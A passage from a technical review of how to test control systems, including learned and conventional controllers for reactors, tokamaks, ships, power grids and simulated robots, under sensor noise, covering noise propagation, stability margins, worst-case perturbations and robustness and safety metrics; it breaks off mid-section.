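Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, include those effects in a test of flow control. They simulate a cylinder in a stream. The cylinder sheds vortices from alternate sides, which makes the sideways force on it, the lift, swing back and forth. The controller rotates the cylinder to reduce drag and lift, timing the rotation by the measured lift. Kong and Fresca add Gaussian noise to the controller's lift reading but compute the score from the true lift and drag.

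Before looking at any noisy result, they required the noiseless run to reproduce the 3.83% improvement they had already measured for this controller. This check catches a test program that accidentally changes the task. They then raised the noise to 59% of the lift's natural variation, and the improvement fell only to 3.63%. That is a small loss for so much noise, but the controller was a formula with two coefficients, not a neural network. It also computed its timing from lift that had passed through a low-pass filter, which removes fast fluctuations and may partly explain the small loss.

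Another experiment in the same paper, which includes neural controllers, uses a chaotic equation and shows how hard it is to judge whether a noise level is large. The noise had a fixed standard deviation of 0.25. In one setting, the true signal under control was about twice as large as the noise. In a calmer setting, it was slightly smaller than the noise, and removing the noise cut the average cost in four test cases from 136 to 65. A controller that works well shrinks the deviations being measured, so noise that is small relative to the uncontrolled signal can dominate the measurements once the controller is working.

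### Which signals, and where the error enters

A controller that uses several signals may be able to compensate for one bad reading with the others. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* corrupts one channel at a time, so its test shows which sensor matters most but not what happens when several are wrong at once. Leaving some channels clean can also favour one controller over another, as in a 2026 study of the EXL-50U tokamak.

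*Observer-Based Model Predictive Control for Isoflux Regulation in the EXL-50U Spherical Tokamak* (Lu, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) simulates three conventional controllers that hold the electric current in the plasma at 500 kiloamperes (kA) and maintain the shape of the plasma's boundary. It adds noise to the plasma current and to the magnetic flux at the boundary, but not to the coil currents or the position of the plasma's magnetic axis. The PID controller acts directly on the noisy current and flux errors. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) and the model predictive controller (MPC) both use a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from the noisy signals, the noise-free signals and a model of the machine. The LQR multiplies this estimate by gains calculated in advance. A difference between PID and the other two may therefore come from the filter and the noise-free signals as much as from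 the control rule.

Many plant signals also pass through a filter before they reach the controller, so the tester has to decide whether to add noise before or after it. Suppose white noise of 1%, sampled fifty times a second, enters a first-order filter with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. The filter reduces the noise to about 0.32% and makes successive samples correlated. Adding the 1% noise after the filter makes it about three times too large and leaves out the correlation. If an engineer measured σ in a recording made after the filter, adding noise of that size before the simulated filter smooths it twice and makes it too small.

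The effect of a given σ depends on the sampling interval. White noise with a σ of 1% has a one-second average that varies by 1% if it is drawn once a second, but by only 0.32% if it is drawn ten times a second. A slow plant responds mainly to that average, so shortening the controller's step without changing σ can make a test easier. To keep the slow part of the noise the same, the tester has to increase σ in proportion to 1/√Δt. The program should also draw noise only when the sensor takes a reading. Otherwise, a solver that divides each control step into smaller ones would add extra noise that depends on its settings.

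How much redundant sensors reduce measurement error depends on whether their errors are independent. A common arrangement gives the controller the median of three sensors. If each has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the median's noise has a standard deviation of about 0.67σ. If one sensor fails and reads far too high, the median becomes the higher of the two good readings, which is only about 0.56σ too high on average. But the median, like an average, does not reduce an error that all three share. A tester who draws three independent errors for a shared fault, such as a wrong calibration factor, therefore simulates protection that the real plant lacks.

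*Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (2026) covers these cases for a simulated aircraft by adding noise or a downward ramp to none, one, two or all three copies of a sensor. It starts with a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels, which makes σ about 1.8% of the signal's maximum, then multiplies that starting variance by 10, 100, 1,000 and 3,162. Because σ is the square root of the variance, "ten times the noise" in this paper means a σ about 3.2 times as large. At the highest noise level, σ equals the signal's maximum.

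### The same noise for every controller

When testers compare two controllers, they should give both the same noise sequences. Otherwise one may look better because it happened to get milder noise. If each controller completes n runs, and the scores of A and B have standard deviations σA and σB and correlation ρ across the shared sequences, the variance of the average difference between them is

(σA² + σB² − 2ρ·σA·σB)/n.

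With independent sequences, ρ is zero. If the two standard deviations are equal and ρ is 0.9, sharing the sequences cuts this variance by a factor of ten. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives an example from 44 runs of a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income. When the runs were analysed in pairs, the estimated change in an index of wealth inequality was between −0.052 and −0.027. When they were treated as independent, the range was −0.097 to 0.018, so it was unclear whether inequality fell. Sharing can increase the variance if ρ is negative, for example if the noise that hurts one controller tends to help the other.

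Both runs can start from the same seed and still get different noise. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains that many simulators take every random number from a single generator. Suppose a plant simulator draws a number to decide whether a valve sticks, but only when the controller moves the valve. If controller A moves it once more than controller B, every later draw in A's run shifts by one place and the noise no longer matches. A simple remedy is to generate each sensor's full noise sequence before the run starts.

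Lu and colleagues tested all three EXL-50U controllers with the same single noise sequence, scaled so that its largest value was 5 kA for the plasma current, or 1% of the target. In a Gaussian sequence of 500 steps, the largest value is usually a little over three standard deviations, so σ was probably about 1.6 kA. Such a limit rules out extreme readings and makes σ depend on the length of the run, because a longer sequence with the same limit would need a smaller σ.

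The scores use the true current and boundary, before noise is added. Errors in the table are root-mean-square values, which give extra weight to large deviations.

| Controller | Current error, clean → noisy | Boundary error, clean → noisy |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 4.19 → 5.54 kA | 2.23 → 2.82 cm |
| LQR | 1.80 → 2.17 kA | 1.68 → 1.63 cm |
| MPC | 1.13 → 1.01 kA | 1.64 → 1.99 cm |

The noisy PID run ended early, after 456 of 500 one-millisecond steps, because the simulator could no longer find a physically reasonable state for the plasma. Lu and colleagues therefore scored all three controllers over those 456 steps. This makes the comparison even, but PID's score does not reflect the early ending. CAPE has a similar case. At 1% noise, its smallest reported sideways error, 5 millimetres, came from a car that failed to finish the lap. When Ali and colleagues average over noise levels, they give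 each such failure a fixed penalty of 0.23 metres, half the width of the track, so that failed runs do not look accurate.

A single noise sequence shows that the PID controller, with those settings, can lose the simulated plasma under noise that never exceeds 1% of the target current, but not how often this happens. It is also weak evidence for small differences, such as LQR's lead over MPC on the boundary. MPC's current error was lower with noise than without, and LQR's boundary error also fell slightly. Both drops are more likely due to chance in this sequence than to a real benefit from noise, though the shorter scoring window complicates the comparison.

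PID also failed when Lu and colleagues combined the noise with a one-millisecond delay, this time after 450 steps. They describe the noise as the same as in the preceding test, so the second failure probably came from the same noise sequence and adds little evidence about how common such failures are. Kong and Fresca's test provides somewhat more evidence because it uses eight starting conditions at each noise level, but they ran only one noise sequence for each combination and acknowledge that they did not measure variation between sequences.

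## How does sensor noise pass through a controller into the plant?

Sensor noise affects the plant only through the controller's actions, and the size of the effect depends mostly on how strongly the controller responds to a change in the reading. A single-variable loop is enough to show the main effects.

### The simplest loop

Let x[k] be the true power of a reactor minus the demanded power at step k, in percentage points. The controller receives x[k] plus white noise n[k] with standard deviation σ, and orders a correction in proportion:

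x[k+1] = x[k] + u[k]

u[k] = −K·(x[k] + n[k])

Here u[k] is the change in power that the drums produce during one step, and the gain K is the share of the measured deviation that the controller tries to remove at once. Combining the two lines gives

x[k+1] = (1 − K)·x[k] − K·n[k].

Without noise, the deviation dies away only if K is between 0 and 2. With noise, every step also adds a random error of size Kσ. White noise is independent of the present deviation, so the variances add. Once the loop has settled, the variance V of x no longer changes from step to step:

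V = (1 − K)²·V + K²σ², so V = σ²·K/(2 − K).

The plant's standard deviation is therefore σ√(K/(2 − K)). The actuator movement is K(x + n), where x and n have variances V and σ², so its standard deviation is Kσ√(2/(2 − K)).

| Gain K | Plant deviation | Actuator movement per step | Steps to cut a sudden deviation below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33σ | 0.21σ | 11 |
| 1 | 1σ | 1.41σ | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.73σ | 3σ | 4 |

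At a gain of K = 0.2, the drums barely respond to any one reading, and the noise in successive readings largely cancels. But after a real change, such as the removal of a neutron-absorbing sample, the controller needs 11 steps to make the correction that a gain of 1 makes in one. A gain of 1.5 overshoots every time, is affected most by noise, and still recovers more slowly than a gain of 1.

The choice between 0.2 and 1 depends on how much the plant itself fluctuates. If a random disturbance with standard deviation w also changes the power at every step, the variance becomes

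V = (K²σ² + w²)/(K·(2 − K)).

The gain that minimises V is 0.2 when w is about 0.22σ, and 0.62 when w equals σ. Without sensor noise, the best gain is exactly 1. Training on clean signals and scoring only tracking therefore pushes the controller toward K = 1. On a plant where w is 0.22σ, the power would vary by about 1.02σ with that controller, compared with 0.5σ at a gain of 0.2.

### Correlated noise and bias

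If successive errors resemble each other, the present deviation already contains earlier noise that looks like the noise now arriving, and the two no longer cancel. Write a = 1 − K and let φ be the correlation between successive errors. The covariance of x and n is −φKσ²/(1 − aφ), and including it in the equation for V multiplies the white-noise variance by

(1 + aφ)/(1 − aφ).

A thermometer with a time constant of 4 seconds, read five times a second, gives φ ≈ 0.95. (This loop leaves out the delay that the thermometer would also add to the signal.) At K = 0.2 the factor is 7.3, which raises the plant's deviation from 0.33σ to 0.90σ. The actuator movement falls from 0.21σ to 0.10σ. A tester who used white noise with the correct σ would underestimate the deviation by a factor of almost three and overestimate the wear on the drum motors by a factor of two.

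A lower gain protects the plant only against fast noise. Under white noise, a gain of 0.2 holds the power three times as closely as a gain of 1. With φ = 0.95, this advantage almost disappears. The deviation at K = 1 is still 1σ, and at K = 1.5 it drops from 1.73σ to 1.03σ. As φ approaches 1, the plant's deviation approaches σ at every gain, because noise that hardly changes acts as a bias. With a constant bias b, the power settles at −b whatever K is.

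### The local gain of a neural network

The loop above has one gain, but a neural network can have a different one at every operating point. Its local gain is the derivative of the action with respect to the measured value. For small noise, a network π produces

u ≈ π(x) + π′(x)·n,

so −π′(x) takes the place of K. Suppose a network has learned the rule u = −tanh(1.5·y), where y is the measured deviation. Near the target, its local gain is 1.5, which is the worst row of the table. When the reading is 2 points off, the output is close to its limit and the local gain is only 0.015. This controller would shake the drums in steady operation and hardly respond to noise during a large change of power. A test that covered only the large change would miss the problem.

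The loop gain also includes the plant's response. At PUR-1, the same command to the auxiliary rod produces a smaller power correction beyond 30 cm of travel than in the middle of the rod's range, so a network with a constant local gain could be aggressive at one rod position and sluggish at another.

With several sensors, the network has a local gain gᵢ for each, and independent noise gives the action a variance of Σgᵢ²σᵢ². A tester can estimate each gᵢ by raising and lowering one reading and dividing the change in action by the change in reading. The change in reading should be about as large as the real noise, because some networks switch abruptly between two actions, and a tiny change that doesn't cross the switching point would give a gain near zero.

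Reinforcement learning can produce such switching even in a loop as simple as this one. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a noise-free, one-variable tracking task where the ideal rule is K = 1. The agents learned something closer to a two-position switch, pushing hard up or hard down, and their actions oscillated around the target. Penalizing different actions at successive steps and at similar readings brought the learned rule close to the ideal line. On a simulated pendulum, the same penalties made one algorithm's actions much smoother but lowered its average score from −146 to −188.

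A more formal way to limit the gain is a Lipschitz bound, a number γ such that the action never changes by more than γ times the change in the readings. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, trained networks with and without such a bound to swing a simulated pendulum upright. The unbounded network had boundaries at which a small change in the measured angle or speed reversed the motor's torque. On clean signals, the unbounded network scored −153 and a network with γ = 4 scored −157. When the readings arrived 0.1 seconds late, only the bounded network could hold the pendulum up.

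Making the bound too tight, at γ = 3, worsened control of the pendulum, which makes sense because the best known strategy involves abrupt reversals. How the designer enforces the bound also matters. In the video game Pong, two methods that keep the network far below its permitted gain never produced a winning player at γ of 20 or less. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) adds that a bound that holds when each sensor's error is at most ε also holds when the root sum of squares of all the errors is at most ε, which is useful for plants with many sensors.

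Both approaches treat readings as similar if they are numerically close. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) instead groups all the states the plant could reach from its previous state, and penalises actions that differ from the group's average action. In a reactor, this would smooth the response to changes that can happen within one step.

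### Actuator limits, wear and memory

A valve or control drum cannot move past the end of its travel, so zero-mean noise in its commands no longer has a zero-mean effect there. If a feedwater valve should be shut but its command fluctuates around zero with standard deviation s, the noise can only open it. For Gaussian fluctuations, the valve will be open by 0.40s on average, so a standard deviation of 2% leaves it 0.8% open.

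Actuators also have a maximum speed. Suppose that noise alone makes the commanded movements fluctuate with a standard deviation three times the largest movement possible in one step. The actuator then runs at full speed in either direction about three quarters of the time. A small real correction changes the motion only in the remaining quarter, so on average about 26% of it gets through, and the controller responds to real changes more slowly than its design suggests.

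Wear depends on the total distance the drums travel. The average size of a Gaussian movement is 0.80 times its standard deviation. With σ = 1% of full power and one step per second, a gain of 0.2 moves the drums the equivalent of about 145 trips between zero and full power per day, and a gain of 1.5 would require about 2,070. Fast oscillation can also overheat motors, as it did when Mysore and colleagues ran learned controllers on a small drone. Their smoother controllers cut the drone's power consumption by almost 80%.

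A controller without memory cannot average noise away, because it reacts to a reading of +1% in the same way whether the previous nine readings were 0% or 1%. It can only reduce the effect of noise by lowering its gain, which also slows its response to real changes. In the one-variable loop, the lack of memory does not worsen tracking when the noise and disturbances are white, because the plant itself adds up the past corrections. But a reactor also contains delayed-neutron sources that no instrument measures, and one power reading is not enough to tell whether they are about to push the power up or down.

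The best controller for a plant whose state is only partly visible generally depends on earlier readings, according to *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (2021). Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021) write in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* that many such plants need a controller with memory just to remain stable. They use recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next.

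A controller with memory can average its last ten readings, which cuts the standard deviation of white noise from σ to 0.32σ. But the average lags the plant by 4.5 steps, and this delay forces the controller to use a lower gain. A Kalman filter avoids much of the delay by using a model to predict the effect of the controller's actions, but it depends on the model being right.

### Why an optimal controller can be fragile

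For a linear plant with Gaussian noise and a cost that grows with the square of the errors and movements, engineers can calculate the best possible controller. This linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller applies fixed gains to a Kalman filter's estimate, as the LQR in the EXL-50U test does. If the same gains act on the exact state, the loop is guaranteed to remain stable even if the actuators have only half the strength that the designer assumed. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such margin is guaranteed when the gains act on an estimate.

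His proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Let m be the real strength of the actuator divided by the assumed strength, so that m = 1 if the model is right. Let q be the penalty on deviations relative to the penalty on actuator movement, and W the intensity of disturbances relative to sensor noise. The loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(d·f), where d = 2 + √(4 + W) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

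The loop becomes unstable if the actuator is 5.6% stronger than assumed when q = W = 1, or 0.09% stronger when q = W = 1,000. Tighter tracking and a stronger response to the readings both reduce the margin, and a suitable choice of q and W makes it arbitrarily small.

This happens because an "optimal" controller is the one with the lowest average cost over the noise the designer specified, on a plant that matches the model exactly. That average does not include the effect of an actuator that is 1% too strong, so optimizing it can sacrifice any amount of tolerance to such an error for a slightly lower cost. When the real actuator differs from the model, the filter's prediction errors vary with the controller's own actions, and the feedback can amplify them. Many LQG controllers still have good margins, but Doyle's result means that a designer has to check each one.

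Forty years later, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that learning can also produce a controller with very small stability margins. The LQG problem is a special case of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the negative of the LQG cost and the agent receives noisy, partial readings. They took a sampled version of Doyle's plant with q = W = 1,000 and searched for a controller without giving the search a model of the plant. The best controller they found had an LQG cost only 8.3% above the optimum, but it became unstable if the actuator was 1.1% stronger or 3.7% weaker than in training.

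That controller had memory but only four adjustable numbers, and Venkataraman and Seiler calculated its expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from simulated runs. The experiment therefore shows that the training objective leads toward fragile controllers on this plant, but not how often training large neural networks produces them. Results from their second plant, a simplified flexible aircraft, suggest that fragility depends partly on chance. Across 25 searches, the tolerated increase in actuator strength ranged from at least 1.3% to at least 31%, although the controllers scored similarly on the training objective.

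On Doyle's plant, training with stronger disturbances reduces the margin further. An error in actuator strength changes the loop's own dynamics, which an outside disturbance does not do. Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied each action during training by 1 + δ, where δ was a random number between −b and b, and tried values of b up to 0.4. As b increased, the margins widened and the average cost on the nominal plant rose. A designer can choose b to trade nominal performance for margin, but the method doesn't guarantee a particular margin.

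Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) later developed a method that does guarantee a stability margin. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* describes how the method alternates between an ordinary training step and a correction, which replaces the network with a nearby one that provably has the required margin. They tested it on a simulated flexible rod standing on a cart, and required stability for actuator strengths from 0.70 to 1.43 times nominal. The network with the guarantee received a reward of about 2,250 out of a possible 4,000, compared with about 3,000 for networks without a guarantee and about 1,500 for a linear controller with the same guarantee.

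The guarantee reduced the network's reward by a quarter, but the network still did much better than the linear controller. The proof applies to a simplified model with a rigid rod, whereas the simulated rod bends. It covers the real machine only if the difference between the model and the machine fits within the margin. The same would be true of a reactor, where the engineer would need a trustworthy simplified model for the proof to be useful.

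An ordinary noise test can easily miss this kind of fragility. If the tester uses the training simulator, the actuator has exactly the strength it had in training, so the controller may score very well at every noise level.

### Random noise and worst-case errors

The calculations so far average over random noise. A worst-case test asks what the most damaging errors of a limited size would do. Let J be the tracking error over a run. The two tests measure

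average case: E[J(n)], where n is random noise with a stated distribution;

worst case: max J(v), over all error sequences v with |v[k]| ≤ ε at every step.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general definition. For each true state s, an adversary ν chooses a reading ν(s) from a set B(s) of permitted readings, for example all those within ε of s on every sensor. The controller acts on ν(s), but the plant evolves from s. The worst case is the ν that gives the lowest expected total reward for that controller.

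If every sensor error in the one-variable loop lies between −ε and ε, both cases can be worked out by hand. At K = 0.2, independent errors spread evenly over that range give the plant's state a standard deviation of 0.19ε, while the worst sequence of errors moves it by ε. That sequence is a constant bias, which real sensors do produce. At K = 1.5, the standard deviation is ε and the worst sequence moves the state by 3ε, but that sequence changes sign at every step, so the worst error pattern depends on the controller.

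The gap grows with the number of sensors. If d sensors have equal local gains g, random errors partly cancel and change the action by about gε√(d/3). The worst combination pushes every sensor in its most harmful direction and changes the action by gεd, which is √(3d) times as much. The ratio is 3.5 for four sensors and 34 for 376, the number of inputs to one of the simulated walking robots that Zhang and colleagues tested, the Humanoid. Their scores for ordinary learned controllers, averaged over 50 episodes, show how much this can matter:

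| Simulated robot | Clean readings | Random errors | Strongest attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

For each robot, the random errors and the attacks had the same maximum size. The Humanoid's higher score under random errors is probably due to chance, since its clean scores varied by more than 1,000 between episodes. A few bad actions can make a walking robot fall and score very low, so a stable reactor might lose much less. But the experiment is clear evidence that a controller can pass a random-noise test and fail a worst-case test of the same size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also distinguishes training methods that protect against sensor noise from those that protect against deliberately chosen errors.

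A controller that passes a worst-case test can still fail under random noise. If it really passes for every error up to ε, it must also pass for random errors up to ε, but a tester has to search for the worst errors and may not find them. An older attack left Walker2d almost unharmed, with a score of 4,589, before a stronger one from Zhang and colleagues brought the score down to 914. Gaussian noise also has no upper limit, so it can exceed ε. If ε is set at three standard deviations, about one reading in 370 will have a larger error.

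The most practical problem is an error outside the permitted set. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested game-playing agents, including some trained with Zhang and colleagues' method to withstand worst-case changes to the image. Slightly brightening the whole image made the specially trained agents collapse but hardly affected ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues had set their limit at one step on a 256-step brightness scale, so the shift was probably larger than anything the training covered. The specially trained agents were not always worse. In the game BankHeist, blurring the image reduced an ordinary agent's score by 98% and one specially trained agent's score by less than 1%.

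A uniform change in brightness is the image equivalent of a sensor bias. At the MIT reactor, a worst-case test with ε set by the channels' random variation would not cover their much larger offset from the thermal power.

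## How is robustness measured against nominal performance?

The same test results can make a controller look robust or fragile, depending on how the tester compares them with nominal performance. Some measures give the best score to the controller that is most accurate under noise, and others to the one whose results change least. Estimating how often the plant crosses a safety limit requires separate measures and usually far more runs.

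### Tracking error and control effort

Let e[k] be the tracking error at step k, computed from the true value, in a run of N steps that last Δt seconds each. Two common scores are

mean absolute error = (1/N)·Σ|e[k]|

cumulative absolute error = Δt·Σ|e[k]|.

A reactor whose power is off target by an average of 0.5 percentage points for 200 seconds has a cumulative error of 100 %-seconds. This error grows with the length of the run, so a run that ends early because the plant failed can get a misleadingly low score. Many papers square the errors before adding them up, which gives large errors more weight. Ten steps with errors of 1 point and one step with an error of 10 points both add up to 10, but their squares add up to 10 and 100.

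For the actuators, the simplest score is the total movement that the controller demands:

control effort = Σ|a[k] − a[k−1]|,

where a[k] is the commanded position at step k. Definitions vary between papers. *Direct Data Driven Natural Gradient Descent for Control* (2026), which compares five controllers for a wheeled robot, reports both the average squared command and the typical change from one command to the next. For a control drum, only the second says much about wear, because a drum that stays at a large angle isn't moving. At the lowest noise level, all five controllers were about equally accurate. At the highest, two of them took roughly twice as long to reach the target as two rivals, but the rivals' commands varied more.

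Control effort can also rise much faster than tracking error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025), a conventional linear-quadratic controller tracked best after the experimenters added noise and disturbances. Its squared error rose by at most about 10%, but its control effort rose by 29%, from 15.18 to 19.6. TD3, one of the learned controllers, used an effort of only 5.9. Because the experimenters added noise and disturbances together, we can't tell how much of either increase came from the sensors.

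### Why rankings can reverse

The degradation J(σ) − J(0) is the increase in error over the nominal run. A tester can also divide the two errors:

ratio = J(σ)/J(0).

The increase and the ratio can disagree about which controller is more robust, as these invented errors (in percentage points of power) illustrate:

| Controller | Nominal error | Error under noise | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
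| A | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 3 |
| B | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 2 |

B has the better ratio, but A has the smaller increase in error and the smaller final error. A is the better choice for an engineer who expects this much noise, because the final error is the one that affects the plant. A's ratio is worse only because its nominal error is smaller, and the ratio grows without limit as the nominal error approaches zero.

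The choice of measure also affects how robust a controller appears. In field tests of a small vessel that collects floating waste, *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) found that noise in the vessel's perception doubled the heading error, from 0.18 to 0.36 radians (about 10° to 21°). The paper calls this a "small increase" and a sign of strong robustness. Whether an error of 21° is acceptable depends on the task, and the vessel still succeeded in every trial under a combination of disturbances.

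The increase can also mislead, because a controller that ignores its sensors has no degradation at any noise level. The single-variable loop from the previous section gives a less extreme case. Suppose a random disturbance with standard deviation w moves the power at every step. With clean signals, the standard deviation of the power is w at a gain of 1 and 1.67w at a gain of 0.2. When the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 1.41w, the standard deviation of the power is 1.73w at both gains. The higher-gain controller has degraded by 0.73w and the lower-gain one by only 0.07w, even though they now perform equally well. The higher gain performs better below this noise level and worse above it.

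### A learned controller and PID on the Rhine

A study of river navigation shows this conflict. In *Robust Path Following on Rivers Using Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Paulig and Okhrin (2023) trained a network to steer a simulated 64-metre tanker model and compared it with a PID controller tuned by automatic search. On a bend of nearly 180° near Düsseldorf harbour, with clean signals, the tanker strayed at most 4.36 metres from the planned path under the network and 26.30 metres under PID.

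Paulig and Okhrin then added Gaussian noise to the measured turning rate and course error, and ran each controller ten times. They set the noise level for each signal to its standard deviation when the network steered down the whole river. In the noisy runs, the network stayed closer to the path than PID, but PID's track differed less from its own noise-free track. They call this an "ambiguous picture" and report similar outcomes in several other scenarios.

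In a narrow channel, the distance from the path matters more than the change in that distance, so the result favours the network. But the distance changed less under PID, which is a reason to test higher noise levels, where the network might lose its lead. The test also gave the network an advantage, because both signals the tuned PID controller used were noisy, while the network also received some clean readings, such as its distance from the path and the water depth.

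The comparison under noise measured only distance from the path. The network's rudder jittered even with clean signals, and Paulig and Okhrin had removed a training penalty on fast rudder changes because it made the steering less accurate. They limited the rudder's movement to 2° per second and judged that the jitter would not damage the rudder. A plant operator would want to see the control effort too.

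### The degradation curve

Testing at several noise levels turns the increase into a curve, D(σ). To reduce it to one number, a tester can take the area under it up to the highest level tested, σmax, and divide by the range:

average degradation = (1/σmax)·∫ D(σ) dσ, from 0 to σmax.

Another summary is the highest tolerable noise level, which is the largest σ for which the controller meets a stated requirement at that level and every lower one.

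*Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following* (Sabaa and Emam, 2026) contains enough data to calculate both. Sabaa and Emam trained a network to steer a simulated electric car and added Gaussian noise to its inputs, which they had rescaled so that σ has no units. The errors below are root-mean-square distances from the path, given as the mean and standard deviation over five noise sequences.

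| Noise level σ | Error (m) | Increase (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.314 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.308 ± 0.008 | −0.006 |
| 0.02 | 0.369 ± 0.031 | 0.055 |
| 0.05 | 1.549 ± 0.546 | 1.235 |
| 0.10 | 2.015 ± 0.337 | 1.701 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an average degradation of 0.93 metres over the full range. The average would have been 0.39 metres if the test had stopped at 0.05, and only 0.01 metres if it had stopped at 0.02. An area therefore can't be interpreted without its range, and extending the range far beyond realistic noise lets the least relevant levels dominate the result.

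If the error must stay below 0.5 metres, the controller passes at a noise level of 0.02 and fails at 0.05, and the threshold could be anywhere between them. At 0.05 the error was already five times its nominal value, although Sabaa and Emam write that the controller degrades sharply only beyond that level, outside the accuracy of typical sensors. They put the satellite positioning of production cars at about 0.036, between the two tested levels, so the controller may fail with ordinary sensors. Testing a few more noise levels in that range would show whether it does.

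The threshold also depends on which requirement the tester applies. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller for simulated flights to Mars and then increased the random disturbances to the spacecraft's motion. These disturbances are process noise, so the test does not measure robustness to sensor noise. As they increased, the spread of the arrival states exceeded its limit before the spacecraft began to miss Mars. The paper compares fuel use only at noise levels where the controller meets every requirement, which is sensible because a controller can use less fuel if it does not have to reach the target.

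Some tests never reach the threshold. The flow controller that Kong and Fresca tested still did better than no control at their highest noise level, so their test gives only a lower bound on the noise the controller can tolerate while meeting that requirement.

### Safety measures

An average tracking error can hide a brief, large deviation. Let x[k] be the true value of a quantity with an upper limit L. Four measures describe how the plant behaves near that limit:

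- The crossing probability is the chance that x reaches L at least once in a run. A tester estimates it by the share of runs in which this happens.
- The smallest margin in a run is min(L − x[k]) over all steps. It is negative if the plant went past the limit.
- The time beyond the limit is Δt times the number of steps with x[k] > L.
- The mean of the worst 5% is the average of the smallest margins in the 5% of runs where they were lowest.

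Suppose the limit is 110% power. Controller C peaks at 104% in each of 100 runs, while D peaks at 102% in 95 runs and at 112% in the other five. The smallest margin in each run averages 7.5 percentage points for D and 6 for C, so D looks better on average. But D crosses the limit in 5% of runs, and the mean margin in its worst 5% is −2 points. The crossing probability alone is also inadequate because it ignores how close the other runs come to the limit, counting a peak of 109.9% the same as one of 102%.

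A percentile is a common alternative to the mean of the worst runs. In 100,000 simulated flights with Gaussian errors in the starting state, Chaudhary and colleagues found that the spacecraft missed its target point by an average of 147,000 km. The 95th percentile was 220,000 km and the worst miss was 397,000 km, against a limit of 577,000 km. One flight in 20 therefore missed by more than 220,000 km, but the mean of the worst 5% would be needed to show how far those flights missed on average.

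### Equal cost and unequal safety in a power grid

Chertkov (2026), in *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?*, found a case where controllers with nearly the same average performance differed in safety. He simulated a standard test grid with 39 nodes (buses) and ten generators. At the start of each three-second run, about 2,725 megawatts of demand disappear at one node, which disturbs the generators and increases the phase-angle difference across some power lines. Chertkov's safety limit is a difference of 90° on any line, beyond which the generators may fall out of step. Without noise, the largest difference is 81°.

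He compared three conventional controllers. The first spreads the lost demand equally over the generators and makes no further corrections. The second, droop control, also adjusts each generator in proportion to its frequency error, and the third is an LQR with scaled-down gains. The cost combines the grid's deviation from its new steady state with the control effort. As the noise rose from zero to its highest level, the cost grew about sevenfold, and the three controllers' cost curves remained almost indistinguishable. Their crossing probabilities did not:

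| Noise level | Equal sharing | Droop | LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.129 | 0.098 | 0.094 |
| 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.301 | 0.285 |

At the highest level, LQR crossed the limit about a quarter less often than equal sharing. The cost does not reflect this difference because it averages over the whole grid and the whole run, while a crossing depends on one line at one moment.

None of these controllers is learned. The noise is random power fluctuation at every node, which disturbs the grid but leaves the sensor readings exact. The experiment is good evidence that testers should measure safety separately, but not that sensor noise would produce differences of this size.

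Chertkov also found that a simulator can produce false crossings. With time steps of 0.02 seconds, the noise-free event appeared to reach 90.4°, just past the limit. With steps of 0.005 seconds or less, the peak settled at 81.1°. The average cost was wrong by only about 6% at the coarse step, so a tester who checked only the cost might have accepted that step size.

### Noise sequences and training runs

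Results vary for two separate reasons. One network performs differently under different noise sequences, and training also involves chance, so the same method produces a different network each time. If a tester trains m networks and runs each with n noise sequences, the variance of the overall average is

sT²/m + sN²/(m·n),

where sT is the standard deviation between networks and sN the standard deviation between noise sequences. More noise sequences reduce only the second term.

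Sabaa and Emam found that one network's error varied by 0.031 metres between noise sequences at σ = 0.02. They also found that ten networks trained in the same way had an average error of 0.336 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.036 metres, apparently without added noise. With these values, testing one network on five sequences gives the average error a standard error of 0.039 metres. Testing it on 100 sequences would reduce this only to 0.036 metres, while testing ten networks on five sequences each would reduce it to 0.012 metres.

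The relevant spread depends on the claim. An operator who plans to install one particular network needs to know how it behaves under many noise sequences. To show that a training method produces robust controllers, researchers need to test several networks trained with it. Kong and Fresca's error bars therefore show the spread between training runs, of which they made eight for most methods.

### Confidence intervals and paired runs

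The standard deviation says how much single runs differ, while a confidence interval says how precisely the test has determined their average. For n independent runs with standard deviation s, the 95% interval is roughly

average ± t·s/√n,

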